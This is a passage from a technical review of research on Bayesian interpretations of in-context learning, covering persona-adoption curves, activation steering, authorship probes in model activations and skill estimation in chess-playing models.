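where ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training data, and ΔK is the penalty for its greater complexity, which depends on a third constant, β. They estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data, and fitted only α, β and γ to the networks' outputs. The resulting blend of the two predictors closely matched the outputs, including under training conditions not used for fitting. The correlation was 0.97 for urns, and the blend explained 97% of the variance for regression.

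Some earlier researchers called the generalising behaviour non-Bayesian, because memorising gives a lower loss on the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. They argue that generalising is optimal for the wider range of tasks, and that a preference for simple solutions explains why a network would learn to do it. This reply makes the Bayesian claim easier to satisfy, since many kinds of behaviour can be justified by some prior. The claim's main support is the close fit with three constants, but that fit covers only sequences from the training tasks, in settings where two predictors explain nearly everything.

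A base model is trained on text by a huge variety of writers, and in these experiments variety favoured generalising. But wider networks memorised more, and real training data contain far more text by some people than by others. A base model could plausibly do both, recognising a famous blogger as an individual and treating an unfamiliar writer as a combination of general habits.

### Fitting the curve

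If a model updates like a Bayesian, a plot of its performance against the number of examples should have a particular shape. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for the probability that the model gives to the next correct example after n examples:

p(n) = [ρ₁P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₁P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn)]

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of a correct example under the right task and under the alternatives, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the priors on the right task and the alternatives. K measures how much evidence each example provides. With ρ₁ = 0.01, P₁ = 0.50, P₂ = 0.25 and K = 1, the probability of a correct example starts at 0.25, reaches 0.39 after 7 examples and is almost 0.50 after 14. It rises slowly at first because the prior on the right task is so low.

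On small transformers trained on GINC, the formula fitted about as well as three alternatives with no Bayesian basis, including a power law. It was best at predicting a whole curve from its first 5%, with a typical error of 4.9% of the average probability, compared with 6.2% for the power law and more for the other two. The fitted priors were roughly equal, as they should be for data drawn equally from five sources.

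Real language models gave less clear results. Across seven post-trained Llama and Gemma models, the average error was 16.3% for the Bayesian formula and between 16.0% and 16.8% for the alternatives. Arora and colleagues therefore claim only that the models' behaviour is compatible with a Bayesian interpretation. The test also can't show whether a model gives each example its correct weight, because K is fitted to the data. A model that counted every example at half its proper value could fit just as well.

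The formula still helps separate a change in the model's prior from a change in its knowledge. Arora and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests and undesirable personality traits. Post-training lowered the fitted priors for these behaviours, but their posteriors still rose close to the maximum when the prompt contained enough examples.

### Do random labels refute it?

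An early objection came from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which gave models 16 examples of a task, such as sentences labelled "positive" or "negative", and then replaced the correct labels with random ones. The experiment covered six language models, the largest of which was the base version of GPT-3, with two ways of scoring the answers, on up to 26 datasets. Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. If the models were inferring the task from the examples, it seems that random labels should have misled them.

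But the labels are a small part of each example, and other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the sentences with text from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the models tested. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. On the Bayesian account, all of these features are evidence about the source, and Xie and colleagues had already argued that the inputs help identify the concept.

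The strength of this reply depends on which alternatives the model considers. Suppose it compares a careful source that labels reviews correctly 95% of the time with one that labels them at random. Each correct label adds 0.64 nats in favour of the careful source, and each wrong one subtracts 2.30. If half the labels are wrong, 16 examples provide 13 nats against the careful source, and an ideal reasoner would still favour it only if the prior odds for it were above about 600,000 to 1. If the careful source is right only 70% of the time, the total against it is 1.4 nats, and prior odds of just over 4 to 1 are enough. Insensitivity to random labels could therefore be reasonable or a serious failure to use evidence, and the experiment doesn't show which.

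The labels still had some effect. When every label was wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10% of its performance on classification, though it still did better than with no examples. Zhou and colleagues report in their survey that other studies also found effects from flipped labels and from the number and order of examples.

Inferring a writer doesn't involve a separate label that could be wrong, but the experiment shows that format and subject can establish what kind of text a model is continuing even when the details are false.

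### The martingale test

A stricter test is whether a model's beliefs are consistent over time. If a Bayesian expects to change its mind in a particular direction, it should have done so already. Its expected future belief must therefore equal its present belief, which is called the martingale property.

In the ferry example, the reporter starts with a probability of 0.6. The next word is "officials" 6.2% of the time, which raises the reporter's probability to 0.97. Any other word lowers it to 0.576 on average. The weighted average, 0.062 × 0.97 + 0.938 × 0.576, is 0.6 again. A single generated text may drift towards one writer, but the drift should cancel out on average over many texts.

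*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applied the idea to data whose order carries no information. Its motivating example is a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have results and a language model generates the rest. If the model's average prediction changes as it generates more patients, it has added evidence that the real results don't contain, and its prediction for a patient depends on whether that patient comes 51st or 100th.

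Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in the models they tested isn't Bayesian. In their main experiment, they gave models 50 coin flips and had them generate more. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Over 100 flips, more of them left that range. Most models also failed the test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed it with sentences about patients' symptoms. In a separate check, the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than it should have as the data increased.

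They acknowledge that long runs are a demanding test. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each flip has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 flips. They also suggest that post-training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3, which matters here because this report is about base models. In ordinary prose, order does carry information, so the probability of a given word may legitimately drift. Only the belief about a fixed source, such as the writer, has to stay constant on average, and their experiments did not involve writers.

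### How much do the violations cost?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesians and measure how much worse this makes their predictions. A model's extra loss compared with a Bayesian predictor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, summed over the sequence. When the order of the sequence shouldn't matter, this extra loss is the error of the model's prediction averaged over all orders, plus the loss added by using just one order.

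Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.60, and the model gives 0.55 when it sees the earlier flips in one order and 0.65 when it sees them in another. The average of its two predictions is right, but each has an expected log loss about 0.005 nats higher than the Bayesian prediction. The model would fail a test for exact agreement, although its predictions are nearly as good as the Bayesian ones.

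After 256 symbols, two sizes of Qwen2.5 had an extra loss of 0.008 to 0.027 nats per symbol on sequences with two or four possible symbols. Chlon and colleagues calculated this after mixing a 1% share of uniform guessing into the predictions to avoid probabilities near zero. At that length, the observed frequencies give almost the same predictions as Bayes' rule, so the researchers also tested short sequences. On those, the models' predictions, averaged over orders, were much closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies, mainly because the models gave some probability to symbols that had not yet appeared.

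These errors are small for predicting coin flips, but not compared with the evidence about a writer, which was mostly between 0.02 and 0.07 nats per token in the estimates from per-author models. An error of 0.02 could be as large as much of that evidence, although errors on prose may differ from those on strings of digits. The effect of order also varied widely between tasks. It was 0.002 nats for one set of exam questions, but when Qwen2.5 answered questions from a set of documents, using one order of the documents instead of averaging over several raised the loss by 0.10 nats per token.

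Much of the sensitivity to order comes from the transformer's positional encodings, which mark where each token is in the sequence. When Chlon and colleagues reset these encodings for each example, the variation between orders fell by a factor of about 21. In a task where the first example had a special role, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. A language model needs word order to process text, and it can't easily ignore order in data where order doesn't matter, such as coin flips.

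The Bayesian account approximates models' outputs well on simple sequences, but no one has shown that it matches a large language model's outputs exactly.

### What happens inside the network?

Chlon and colleagues also looked in the models' activations for the information a Bayesian would need. For coin flips, the numbers of heads and flips are enough to determine the posterior. Probes recovered both numbers almost perfectly in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then ran Qwen on two prompts with different counts and copied a small part of its activations from the first run into the second. This moved the second run's prediction about 85% to 88% of the way to the first run's, while copying random parts had almost no effect.

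The network therefore contains the relevant counts and uses them. That partly supports the second claim, since the counts and the prior determine the posterior, but it doesn't show that the network stores the posterior itself. Riechers and colleagues cite studies that found more direct traces of such posteriors in networks trained on artificial data.

The third claim has the least support. Counting and then applying a simple formula would explain the copying experiment just as well as explicit updating over possible biases. Zhou and colleagues describe rival theories in which a transformer's layers do something like gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train networks, on the examples in the prompt. Later studies in the survey dispute this, finding that information flows differently in learning from a prompt and in gradient descent, and that the two respond differently to the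 order of the examples.

The theories are hard to tell apart by their predictions because different procedures can give the same answer, as counting heads and applying Bayes' rule do for the coin. In one study in the survey, small transformers solving regression problems resembled different standard algorithms depending on their depth and the noise in the data, but their answers approached the Bayesian one as the models got larger.

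Estimating how much context a model needs only requires the first claim to be roughly true, because a network that reaches the Bayesian prediction by some other route needs the same amount of text. The exact comparisons so far use coins, urns and regression problems, where researchers can calculate the correct posterior. Nobody can calculate it for the writer of a real text, so experiments with writers and personas have to rely on indirect measures.

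## How fast does a model take on a persona as examples accumulate?

Questionnaires are easier to study than ordinary prose because each answer is separate evidence about whoever is answering, and an experimenter can add answers one at a time. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2026) used questionnaires to measure how quickly examples move a model towards a persona. It also tested activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its internal activations. One short formula predicted the combined effect of examples and steering.

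Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has had post-training. Every question has the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", followed by a statement. For example, a persona with a strong interest in science would answer "Yes" to the invented statement "I like reading about new discoveries". The context contains N such questions, or shots, each with the persona's answer, and then a new question. The researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the persona's answer to the new question. The persona's answer was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model could not do well by always giving the same answer.

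The main experiment used five personas and up to 128 shots, averaging the probability over 100 random question sequences for each number of shots. The personas had traits or outlooks that post-training discourages, so the model rarely gave their answers at first. The researchers also chose personas they expected the model to match almost perfectly within 128 shots, so the results show the shape of the transition but not how often a model makes one.

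### The three terms of the formula

The formula compares two hypotheses: the speaker has the persona, or the speaker doesn't. The log-odds for the persona are

L = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

- b is the starting log-odds, with no examples and no steering.
- γN^(1−α) is the evidence from N shots.
- a·m is the effect of steering with strength m, where a is the effect of one unit of strength.

To derive the evidence term, Bigelow and colleagues first assume that each answer a hypothesis gets wrong lowers its log-likelihood by a fixed amount. All N answers in the context fit the persona and none fits the alternative, so the evidence should grow in proportion to N. Earlier studies of long prompts, however, had found that a model's avoidable loss on the n-th example falls roughly as A/n^α, where A and α are constants. Adding this up over N examples gives

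Σ A/n^α ≈ [A/(1−α)] × N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

If α is between 0 and 1, the total keeps growing, but each example adds less than the one before.

This slowdown is an empirical finding about language models and does not follow from Bayes' rule. An ideal reasoner might also slow down, because the speakers it has not yet ruled out would be increasingly similar to the persona. Alternatively, models may make poor use of long contexts. The formula fits equally well in either case.

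The last step converts log-odds to a probability. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a speaker with the persona always gives the persona's answer and that any other speaker never does. The probability of the persona's answer is then the same as the posterior for the persona:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

This produces an S-curve, because a nat of evidence changes P very little when P is already close to 0% or 100%. Raising L from −3 to −2 increases P from 5% to 12%, while raising it from −0.5 to 0.5 increases P from 38% to 62%.

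The formula's assumptions are not quite consistent. If other speakers never gave the persona's answers, a single such answer would prove that the speaker had the persona. But in the evidence term, these answers are only unlikely from other speakers. The formula is therefore better read as a description of how models behave than as what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the questionnaire.

### A worked example

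Suppose that b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5 for the persona with an interest in science. (These values are invented.) With α = 0.5, the evidence is 1.5 times the square root of the number of shots. The last two columns show what happens if steering adds 3 to the log-odds:

| Shots | Log-odds | Probability of the persona's answer | Log-odds with steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
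| 0 | −6.0 | 0.2% | −3.0 | 5% |
| 4 | −3.0 | 5% | 0.0 | 50% |
| 9 | −1.5 | 18% | +1.5 | 82% |
| 16 | 0.0 | 50% | +3.0 | 95% |
| 25 | +1.5 | 82% | +4.5 | 99% |
| 36 | +3.0 | 95% | +6.0 | 99.8% |

The first example adds 1.5 nats to the log-odds and the seventeenth adds 0.18, but the probability rises fastest in the middle of the table, where the log-odds are near zero.

Setting L to zero gives the crossover point, the number of shots at which the persona becomes as likely as not:

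N\* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Without steering, this is (6 / 1.5)² = 16 shots. Steering that adds 3 reduces it to (3 / 1.5)² = 4, and steering that subtracts 3 raises it to (9 / 1.5)² = 36.

The prior matters more here than when every shot adds the same amount of evidence, because later shots add less and the model needs many more of them to make up for a low starting point. Making the persona ten times rarer lowers b by 2.3, which moves the crossover from 16 shots to 31. If every shot were worth 0.375 nats, the crossover would still be at 16 shots for the original persona, but the rarer one would need only 22.

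### Why steering resembles a change of prior

To build a steering vector for an interest in science, researchers could run the model on a set of questions with the answers that a science enthusiast would give, and record its activations at the final token in one chosen layer. They do the same with the opposite answers, average the activations over each set, and subtract the second average from the first. Whatever the two sets have in common, such as the format of the questions, mostly cancels out. To steer the model, they add m times the resulting vector to its activations at that layer while it processes a new text. A negative m steers it away from the persona.

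Bigelow and colleagues connect this to priors through the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activations. Suppose that the log-odds for the persona are a linear function of the activations v:

L = w·v + k

Adding m·d to v, where d is the steering vector, changes L by m × (w·d). This amount is the same for every text, so steering changes the prior, which is the part of the log-odds that doesn't depend on the text. The effect of examples, however, depends on what they contain.

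It follows that the probability of the persona's answer should be an S-curve in steering strength as well as in N^(1−α), and that the effects of steering and examples should add in the log-odds. Both predictions held within a limited range of steering strengths. Because the effects add, a small increase in steering can change the model's behaviour sharply if the context has already brought it close to the crossover, but has little effect when the context is far from it.

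### How well the formula fits

The researchers fitted the four constants separately for each persona and model, then predicted the results for steering strengths left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five personas, and the correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. These correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and both were 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The fit was also good for the larger Llama-3.1-70B (0.98), which began to match a persona after only a few examples.

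These figures don't show that the formula can predict how a model will respond to a new persona, because the data used for fitting included every persona and every number of shots and left out only some steering strengths. For a new persona, someone would first have to measure part of the curve. The fit was also weaker, at 0.87, for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science. For some of these, the probability rose more sharply or levelled off earlier than for the discouraged personas.

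A good fit doesn't show that the model has taken on a character, either. In another test, the examples labelled sentences about finance with the words "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped around. This test involved no persona, and the model needed far more shots, but the formula still had a correlation of 0.96. The formula seems to describe how models pick up patterns from examples in general. In the questionnaires, the pattern could have been simply to give the answer that the assistant would normally reject.

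The curves are smooth partly because they are averages. If the model switched abruptly in every sequence, but after 10 shots in some and 25 in others, the average would still rise gradually. Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages better than the raw data. The crossover point therefore doesn't show when a model will switch in a particular conversation.

The amount of evidence in a shot also varies. When Arora and colleagues fitted their Bayesian formula to small models trained on artificial data, longer examples generally provided more evidence. A crossover at 16 yes-or-no answers is therefore a poor guide to how many paragraphs of prose a model would need.

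### Where steering stops acting like a prior

The formula worked for steering strengths between −3 and 3 or only between −1.5 and 1.5, depending on the persona. At much greater strengths, the probability moved towards 50%, even when the context contained many examples. A strong enough prior in favour of the persona should instead push it towards 100%. The model had stopped responding to the evidence, which no change of prior would cause.

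*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains how this can happen. A transformer repeatedly rescales its activations to a standard size, so as the steering vector grows, the part that came from the prompt makes up a smaller share of the total. In the limit, the output depends only on the steering vector.

They also measured the effect of steering on free-form text in eleven models, including base models. For each steering strength, they generated 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts, and another language model judged whether the target concept, such as joy, was present. The concept's frequency mostly followed an S-curve as steering strength increased, except when steering made punctuation the most likely next token, which made the text incoherent. On ordinary web text, steering in either direction raised the models' loss, at first roughly in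 proportion to the square of the strength.

Steering doesn't work in some models, even at moderate strengths. Bigelow and colleagues found no clear effect in phi-4-mini-instruct. They suggest that this model may represent the personas non-linearly, or that their method may have produced poor vectors for it. They also built vectors from prompts with several examples instead of a single question. These vectors had a weaker effect when scaled to the same length, and the researchers could not explain why.

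The claim that steering adds the same amount for every text is also true only on average. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering moved the average answer in the intended direction but moved 29% to 43% of individual answers the opposite way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces such failures mainly to the examples used to build the vector. Each pair of contrasting examples gives its own difference in activations, and steering works poorly when these differences point in inconsistent directions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that, across model families, steering also works better when the activations for the two sets of examples are well separated.

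### From questionnaires to free-form answers

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used a broader test of whether a model has taken on a persona than a choice between "Yes" and "No". Its 15 personas were ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Ada Lovelace, and five types, such as a 1930s radio engineer. The context contained up to 32 first-person questions and answers about the persona's life that did not state who it was. The researchers then asked Llama 3.3 70B Instruct five questions about its identity, such as its name and occupation, five times each. A judge model decided whether each answer came from the persona.

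| Biographical facts | Answers given as the persona |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3% |
| 6 | 10.4% |
| 10 | 25.1% |
| 15 | 37.3% |
| 20 | 46.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% |

These averages don't fit any single curve of the kind Bigelow and colleagues describe. The log-odds rose by about 3.7 between 4 and 6 facts, but by only 0.14 between 20 and 32. For any α between 0 and 1, the formula predicts a larger rise over the second interval. The figure for 4 facts is imprecise because it is based on one answer out of 375, but even several more such answers would leave a large mismatch.

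The averages combine very different personas. The model adopted the more famous ones in 80% to 100% of its answers and some obscure ones in none. Averaging early S-curves with flat lines would produce a steep rise followed by a plateau well below 100%. How well the model already knows a persona seems to matter more than the amount of context, as it did when models named authors.

The kind of context matters too. The model answered the identity questions in character 100% of the time when given a written description that named the persona and set out its era and manner of speaking, but 50% of the time when it had to work out who was speaking from 32 facts.

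In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests with fewer personas. For one very well-known historical figure, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct's answers did follow the S-curve, crossing over at around six facts. For three US presidents, 40% to 60% of answers were related to the presidents after 32 facts. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced essentially no change of persona, even with 90 examples. The researchers suggest that examples can move a model only towards characters already well represented in its training data.

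They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to adopt a persona, then gave it examples that contradicted the persona, in which questions were answered as an ordinary AI assistant would answer them. When the model had been fine-tuned for two passes through the data, these examples undid 68% of the persona's effect on answers to unrelated questions. When it had been fine-tuned for five passes, they undid only 14%. This is roughly what one would expect if fine-tuning raises the prior for the persona, since a higher prior takes more evidence to overcome.

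A post-trained model may pick up a persona differently from a base model, because it can treat the examples as a request. When one reader tried to repeat the experiment with all the examples in a single message, Llama sometimes commented on them instead, remarking that the user seemed to be piecing together a profile of someone. In reply, Berczi and colleagues agreed that models often realise that the user wants them to adopt a persona, and described the effect as largely role-play. The number of examples a chat model needs may therefore partly reflect how many it takes to make that request clear.

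### Reading the persona from the activations

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) examined a model's activations instead of relying on yes-or-no answers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a list of first-person statements from one of three personas, including one with an interest in science, followed by the words "Another statement about myself:". They had already recorded the average activations at that point after 128 other statements from each persona. They then expressed the activations for each new list as a weighted combination of the three averages, with weights that sum to one.

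The method gives each of the three personas a weight of one third before any statements. After 128 statements, the weight on the right persona averaged about 0.95. For one of the personas, it was 0.40 after one statement, 0.50 after four, 0.60 after 16 and 0.73 after 64. There was no slow start, probably because the method begins with the three personas equal instead of with one very unlikely persona. The high final weight shows only that 128 statements from a persona produce activations similar to those from another 128 statements from the same persona.

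Mixed lists are more informative. Yan and colleagues combined statements from two personas in lists of 32 and found that the weights followed the proportions almost exactly. Suppose 24 statements fitted one persona, eight fitted the other, and each provided 0.5 nats of evidence. The net evidence would be 8 nats in favour of the first persona. An ideal reasoner who believed that one of the two had written the whole list would be more than 99.9% sure it was the first, whereas a weight that follows the proportions would be about 0.75. The activations could represent a single speaker with both sets of traits, which is a sensible conclusion from such a list, or they could be little more than a running average of the statements. These results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

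When Yan and colleagues switched to yes-or-no questions with five personas, the weight on the right one rose only to about 0.7. It still tracked the log-odds of the model's answers, with a correlation of 0.92 across different numbers of examples. They tentatively suggest that the weight stayed lower because a list of answers contains less information about the speaker than the statements themselves do. If only one of the five personas would agree with a statement, a "Yes" identifies that persona and provides ln 5 = 1.61 nats of information, while a "No" only rules that persona out and provides ln(5/4) = 0.22 nats.

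### What changes in a base model

All the persona curves in this section so far come from post-trained models. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, compared six base models with seven post-trained models built from them, but did not vary the number of examples. They put a short statement about a person before a question with two possible answers, changed one of 57 attributes, such as the person's willingness to take risks, and measured how far the log-odds of the answers moved.

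The base models responded to the persona statements too. Depending on the model, the average effect after post-training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times as large as before. A larger effect doesn't necessarily mean that a model has inferred more about the person, because a model that gives more extreme probabilities in general will also show larger changes in log-odds. But overall scale doesn't explain all the differences, since the first stage of OLMo-3's post-training strengthened most effects and weakened those of gender.

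These measurements also suggest that the formula's constants won't carry over from one setting to another. Zhou and colleagues tried to predict the effects of reworded prompts from the patterns they had measured with the original wording, adjusting only the overall strength. In all six pairs of models tested this way, measuring the patterns again gave better predictions. If rewording can change the effect of a single persona statement, it could plausibly change γ too.

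Base models can identify a simple task from very few examples. Yan and colleagues tested twelve models, most of them base models, on word pairs for tasks such as translating into French or giving the opposite. After one pair, a model's activations indicated which of five tasks it was doing no more accurately than chance. After four pairs, they indicated the right task at least 97% of the time. Personas are harder to identify because a trait such as an interest in science fits many people, while a pair like "hot: cold" fits very few tasks.

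Arora and colleagues found lower priors for discouraged traits after post-training, so a base model should start with a higher b for these traits than a post-trained model. In the worked example, raising b from −6 to −4 would reduce the crossover from 16 shots to about 7. For a persona that resembles the assistant, the base model should start with a lower b than the post-trained model.

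## Where in the network does information about the writer appear?

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates. In a base model, a token's activations can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole text. The model predicts the next token from the last token's activations after the final layer. Anything the model has inferred about the writer must therefore reach those activations in some form to affect the prediction.

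### Telling Eliot from Woolf

In *What's in a prompt?*, Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025) looked for information about the author in the activations of the base model Llama-3.2-1B. They cut George Eliot's *Silas Marner* and Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* into excerpts of 4 to 128 tokens and recorded the last token's activations after each of the model's 16 layers. The cuts ignored sentence boundaries, so an excerpt could end on a comma or partway through a word. For each excerpt length and layer, the researchers trained a linear probe on 70% of the excerpts to tell the two novels apart, then tested it on the rest.

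The probes were right over 90% of the time when the excerpts were long enough and the layer was deep enough. In the first few layers, the last token's activations mostly reflect that token alone, because attention, which moves information between tokens, has not yet brought in much from the earlier ones. A four-token excerpt has little earlier text to draw on at any layer. Three other base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

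This accuracy is roughly what an ideal reasoner would achieve if each token provided 0.05 nats of evidence about the author. Such a reasoner, choosing between two equally likely authors, would be right for about 90% of 64-token excerpts and 96% of 128-token ones. Eliot and Woolf may differ by more than 0.05 nats per token, but the comparison suggests that one token's activations can retain a good part of the evidence in a passage.

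Sarfati and colleagues then tried 13 novels by seven authors, with 128-token excerpts and a small neural network as the probe. It picked the right book 75% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Its mistakes were far more common between books by the same author:

| Author | Books | Confusion with the author's other books | Confusion with other authors' books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melville | 2 | 6.6% | 2.1% |
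| Austen | 3 | 37.5% | 1.5% |
| Twain | 2 | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| Hawthorne | 2 | 45.6% | 3.3% |
| Woolf | 2 | 44.8% | 2.1% |

If the activations identified only the author, the probe would confuse an author's two books half the time. The rates for Hawthorne and Woolf are close to that, but Melville's is well below it, so the activations for his books must also contain a lot of information about the individual book. This is unsurprising, since *Moby-Dick* is about whaling and *Pierre* is a family drama on land.

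### Style or subject matter?

With one book per author, telling Eliot from Woolf is the same task as telling *Silas Marner* from *Mrs Dalloway*. Characters' names would help, and so would the 64 years between the two books.

Sarfati and colleagues tested the role of word order by splitting the excerpts into blocks of 1, 4 or 32 tokens and shuffling the blocks. When both novels had the same block size, the probes were right 97%, 95% and 92% of the time respectively, so they did best when no word order was left. The researchers conclude that the signature they call style may lie in word choice rather than syntax. But word choice also reflects the subject, and a name is just as recognisable in a shuffled passage.

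A test with translations also suggests that content matters. A probe that separated Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* from Hugo's *Ninety-Three* in French with 79% accuracy scored 82% on the English translations without retraining. It scored 63% to 65% on pairs that included a novel by Zola. Translation keeps the plot and the names but can preserve little of an author's French phrasing.

In the best control for topic, researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write fiction in a nineteenth-century style on the same six topics, including guilt, sailing and marriage. Linear probes on Llama's activations could still separate the two writers with high accuracy. Llama could not have memorised the text, because it was new, and both writers were imitating the same period. This is good evidence that activations can distinguish writers on matched topics. However, the probes may have picked up each GPT model's favourite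 character names, and two AI systems may differ in other ways than two novelists do.

Differences in period can't fully explain the results of the 13-book test either. Its novels by Hawthorne and Melville all appeared in America between 1850 and 1852, yet the probe rarely confused either author with anyone else.

To check for memorisation, Sarfati and colleagues gave base models passages from the novels. The models did not reproduce substantial parts of what came next, so verbatim recall is an unlikely explanation. A model could still have learned which names and subjects go together in a famous book.

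### Which features identify an author?

In *Looking for the Inner Music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) separated author from book more clearly by testing on novels they had left out of training. They fine-tuned language models to identify either the author (out of 27 novelists) or the genre (out of five) of a single sentence of 20 to 50 words. The two largest models, Llama-3-8B and Flan-T5-XL, named the author correctly over 50% of the time and the genre over 70%. On the unseen novels, their accuracy was about 6.5 times chance for authors and 2.5 times chance for genres, which works out to roughly 24% and 50%. Much of what the models had learned was therefore specific to particular books, but some of it carried over to an author's other work.

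The researchers then altered the sentences to see which changes lowered accuracy on the unseen novels:

- Removing capital letters and punctuation made authors slightly harder to identify but hardly affected genre. Individuals have punctuation habits, while a genre contains many individuals.
- Masking names lowered accuracy by an average of 9% for Llama and 4% for Flan-T5.
- Masking common function words lowered it a lot, but masking the same number of random words lowered it even more.
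- Shuffling the words was among the most harmful changes for both tasks. It brought Flan-T5 below a simple classifier that ignores word order.

Pronouns were the most important group of function words for Flan-T5 on both tasks. They indicate both the point of view, such as first or third person, and whom the author writes about. "Her" and "she" were especially characteristic of the female novelists, and "we", "us", "our" and "his" of the male ones. Flan-T5 also did better on authors who used words in unusual contexts, but genres showed no such relationship.

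The shuffling result and Sarfati and colleagues' result come from different tests, which may explain why they seem to conflict. Hicke and Mimno's models were trained on normal sentences and then tested on scrambled ones by 27 authors. Sarfati and colleagues seem to have trained new probes on the scrambled text, and these could rely on whatever vocabulary still separated two books. Vocabulary can be enough to tell two novels apart even if a model normally relies heavily on word order.

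Memorised text is a larger worry here. Before any fine-tuning, Hicke and Mimno told Llama-3-8B that it had seen each sentence in training and asked for the author. It was right for 33% of the sentences, and for 88% of those by Dickens. Flan-T5-XL was right for only one sentence. Llama's accuracy was higher for authors with longer Wikipedia pages. Hicke and Mimno treat these answers as a sign of memorisation because they assume that a base model has no stylistic profile of each novelist. That assumption is doubtful, since later models can identify who wrote texts that were never public. A model that answered "Dickens" whenever a sentence sounded Victorian would also score well on Dickens. Flan-T5's results are cleaner evidence about style, because it could learn the authors only from the fine-tuning data.

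### What a probe can't show

A successful probe shows that information about the author is present, but not that the network uses it. Every activation is computed from the text, so some evidence about the author will remain even in a network that doesn't use it.

Comparing models with the same information but different performance shows how large the gap between having information and using it can be. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, studied models fine-tuned to judge whether two passages from research papers had the same authors. These are encoders, which read a passage in both directions and do not generate text, so they are not base models. All of them started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same data. They differed in how they compared two passages:

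- Mean pooling averages the activations of all the tokens in each passage and compares the two averages.
- Late interaction finds the most similar token in the other passage for each token, then adds up the similarities.

The model with late interaction placed 49% of the other passages by the same authors in its top 20 results, while the model with mean pooling placed 12%. Yet probes for features such as word length, punctuation and the frequency of function words gave nearly identical results at every layer in both models, and even in an off-the-shelf encoder that had never trained on authorship. For average word length, the probes explained about 57% of the variation in every model. The stylistic information was equally available, so it could not explain the difference in performance. However, the probes covered only nine kinds of feature, and the models may differ in other information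 about authors.

To find where the models used the information, Kulumba and colleagues used activation patching, which Chlon and colleagues had tried on coin flips. Each test used three passages of about 130 tokens: one passage, a second by the same authors, and a third by different authors. While the model processed the different-author passage, they replaced its activations at one layer with those from the same-author passage and checked whether this restored the correct judgement. It did so reliably from layer 10 onwards with mean pooling, but only from layer 16 with late interaction.

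The researchers had predicted this order from how the models learn. Averaging gives every token an equal share of each training update and forces the network to gather evidence about the author into a form that averaging preserves. Late interaction updates only the tokens it matched, so the network can keep refining individual tokens until the last layers.

Replacing an early layer worked less well than replacing a late one, and the paper's description of the method doesn't explain why. If the replacement covers all the activations at a layer, every later layer should compute exactly what it would for the same-author passage, so replacing an early layer should work at least as well. The mismatch between probe results and performance is the firmer finding, and it doesn't depend on patching.

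### Player skill in chess

Chess is a cleaner test, because every player has a rating and researchers can measure how well a model plays. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained small language models on 16 million online games to predict the next character of the game record. The models never saw the players' ratings, but estimating a player's skill would help them predict the moves.

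Karvonen trained linear probes to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, using activations from turns 25 to 35. The best probe was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer model, compared with 69.3% on an untrained copy of the network with random weights. Training therefore accounts for the difference of about 21 percentage points.

The probe for skill was most accurate at the final layer, but probes for the positions of the pieces were near their best by layer 12. Karvonen suggests that the model computes the board position and some possible moves while separately estimating skill, and that this estimate influences the choice of move at the end of the network.

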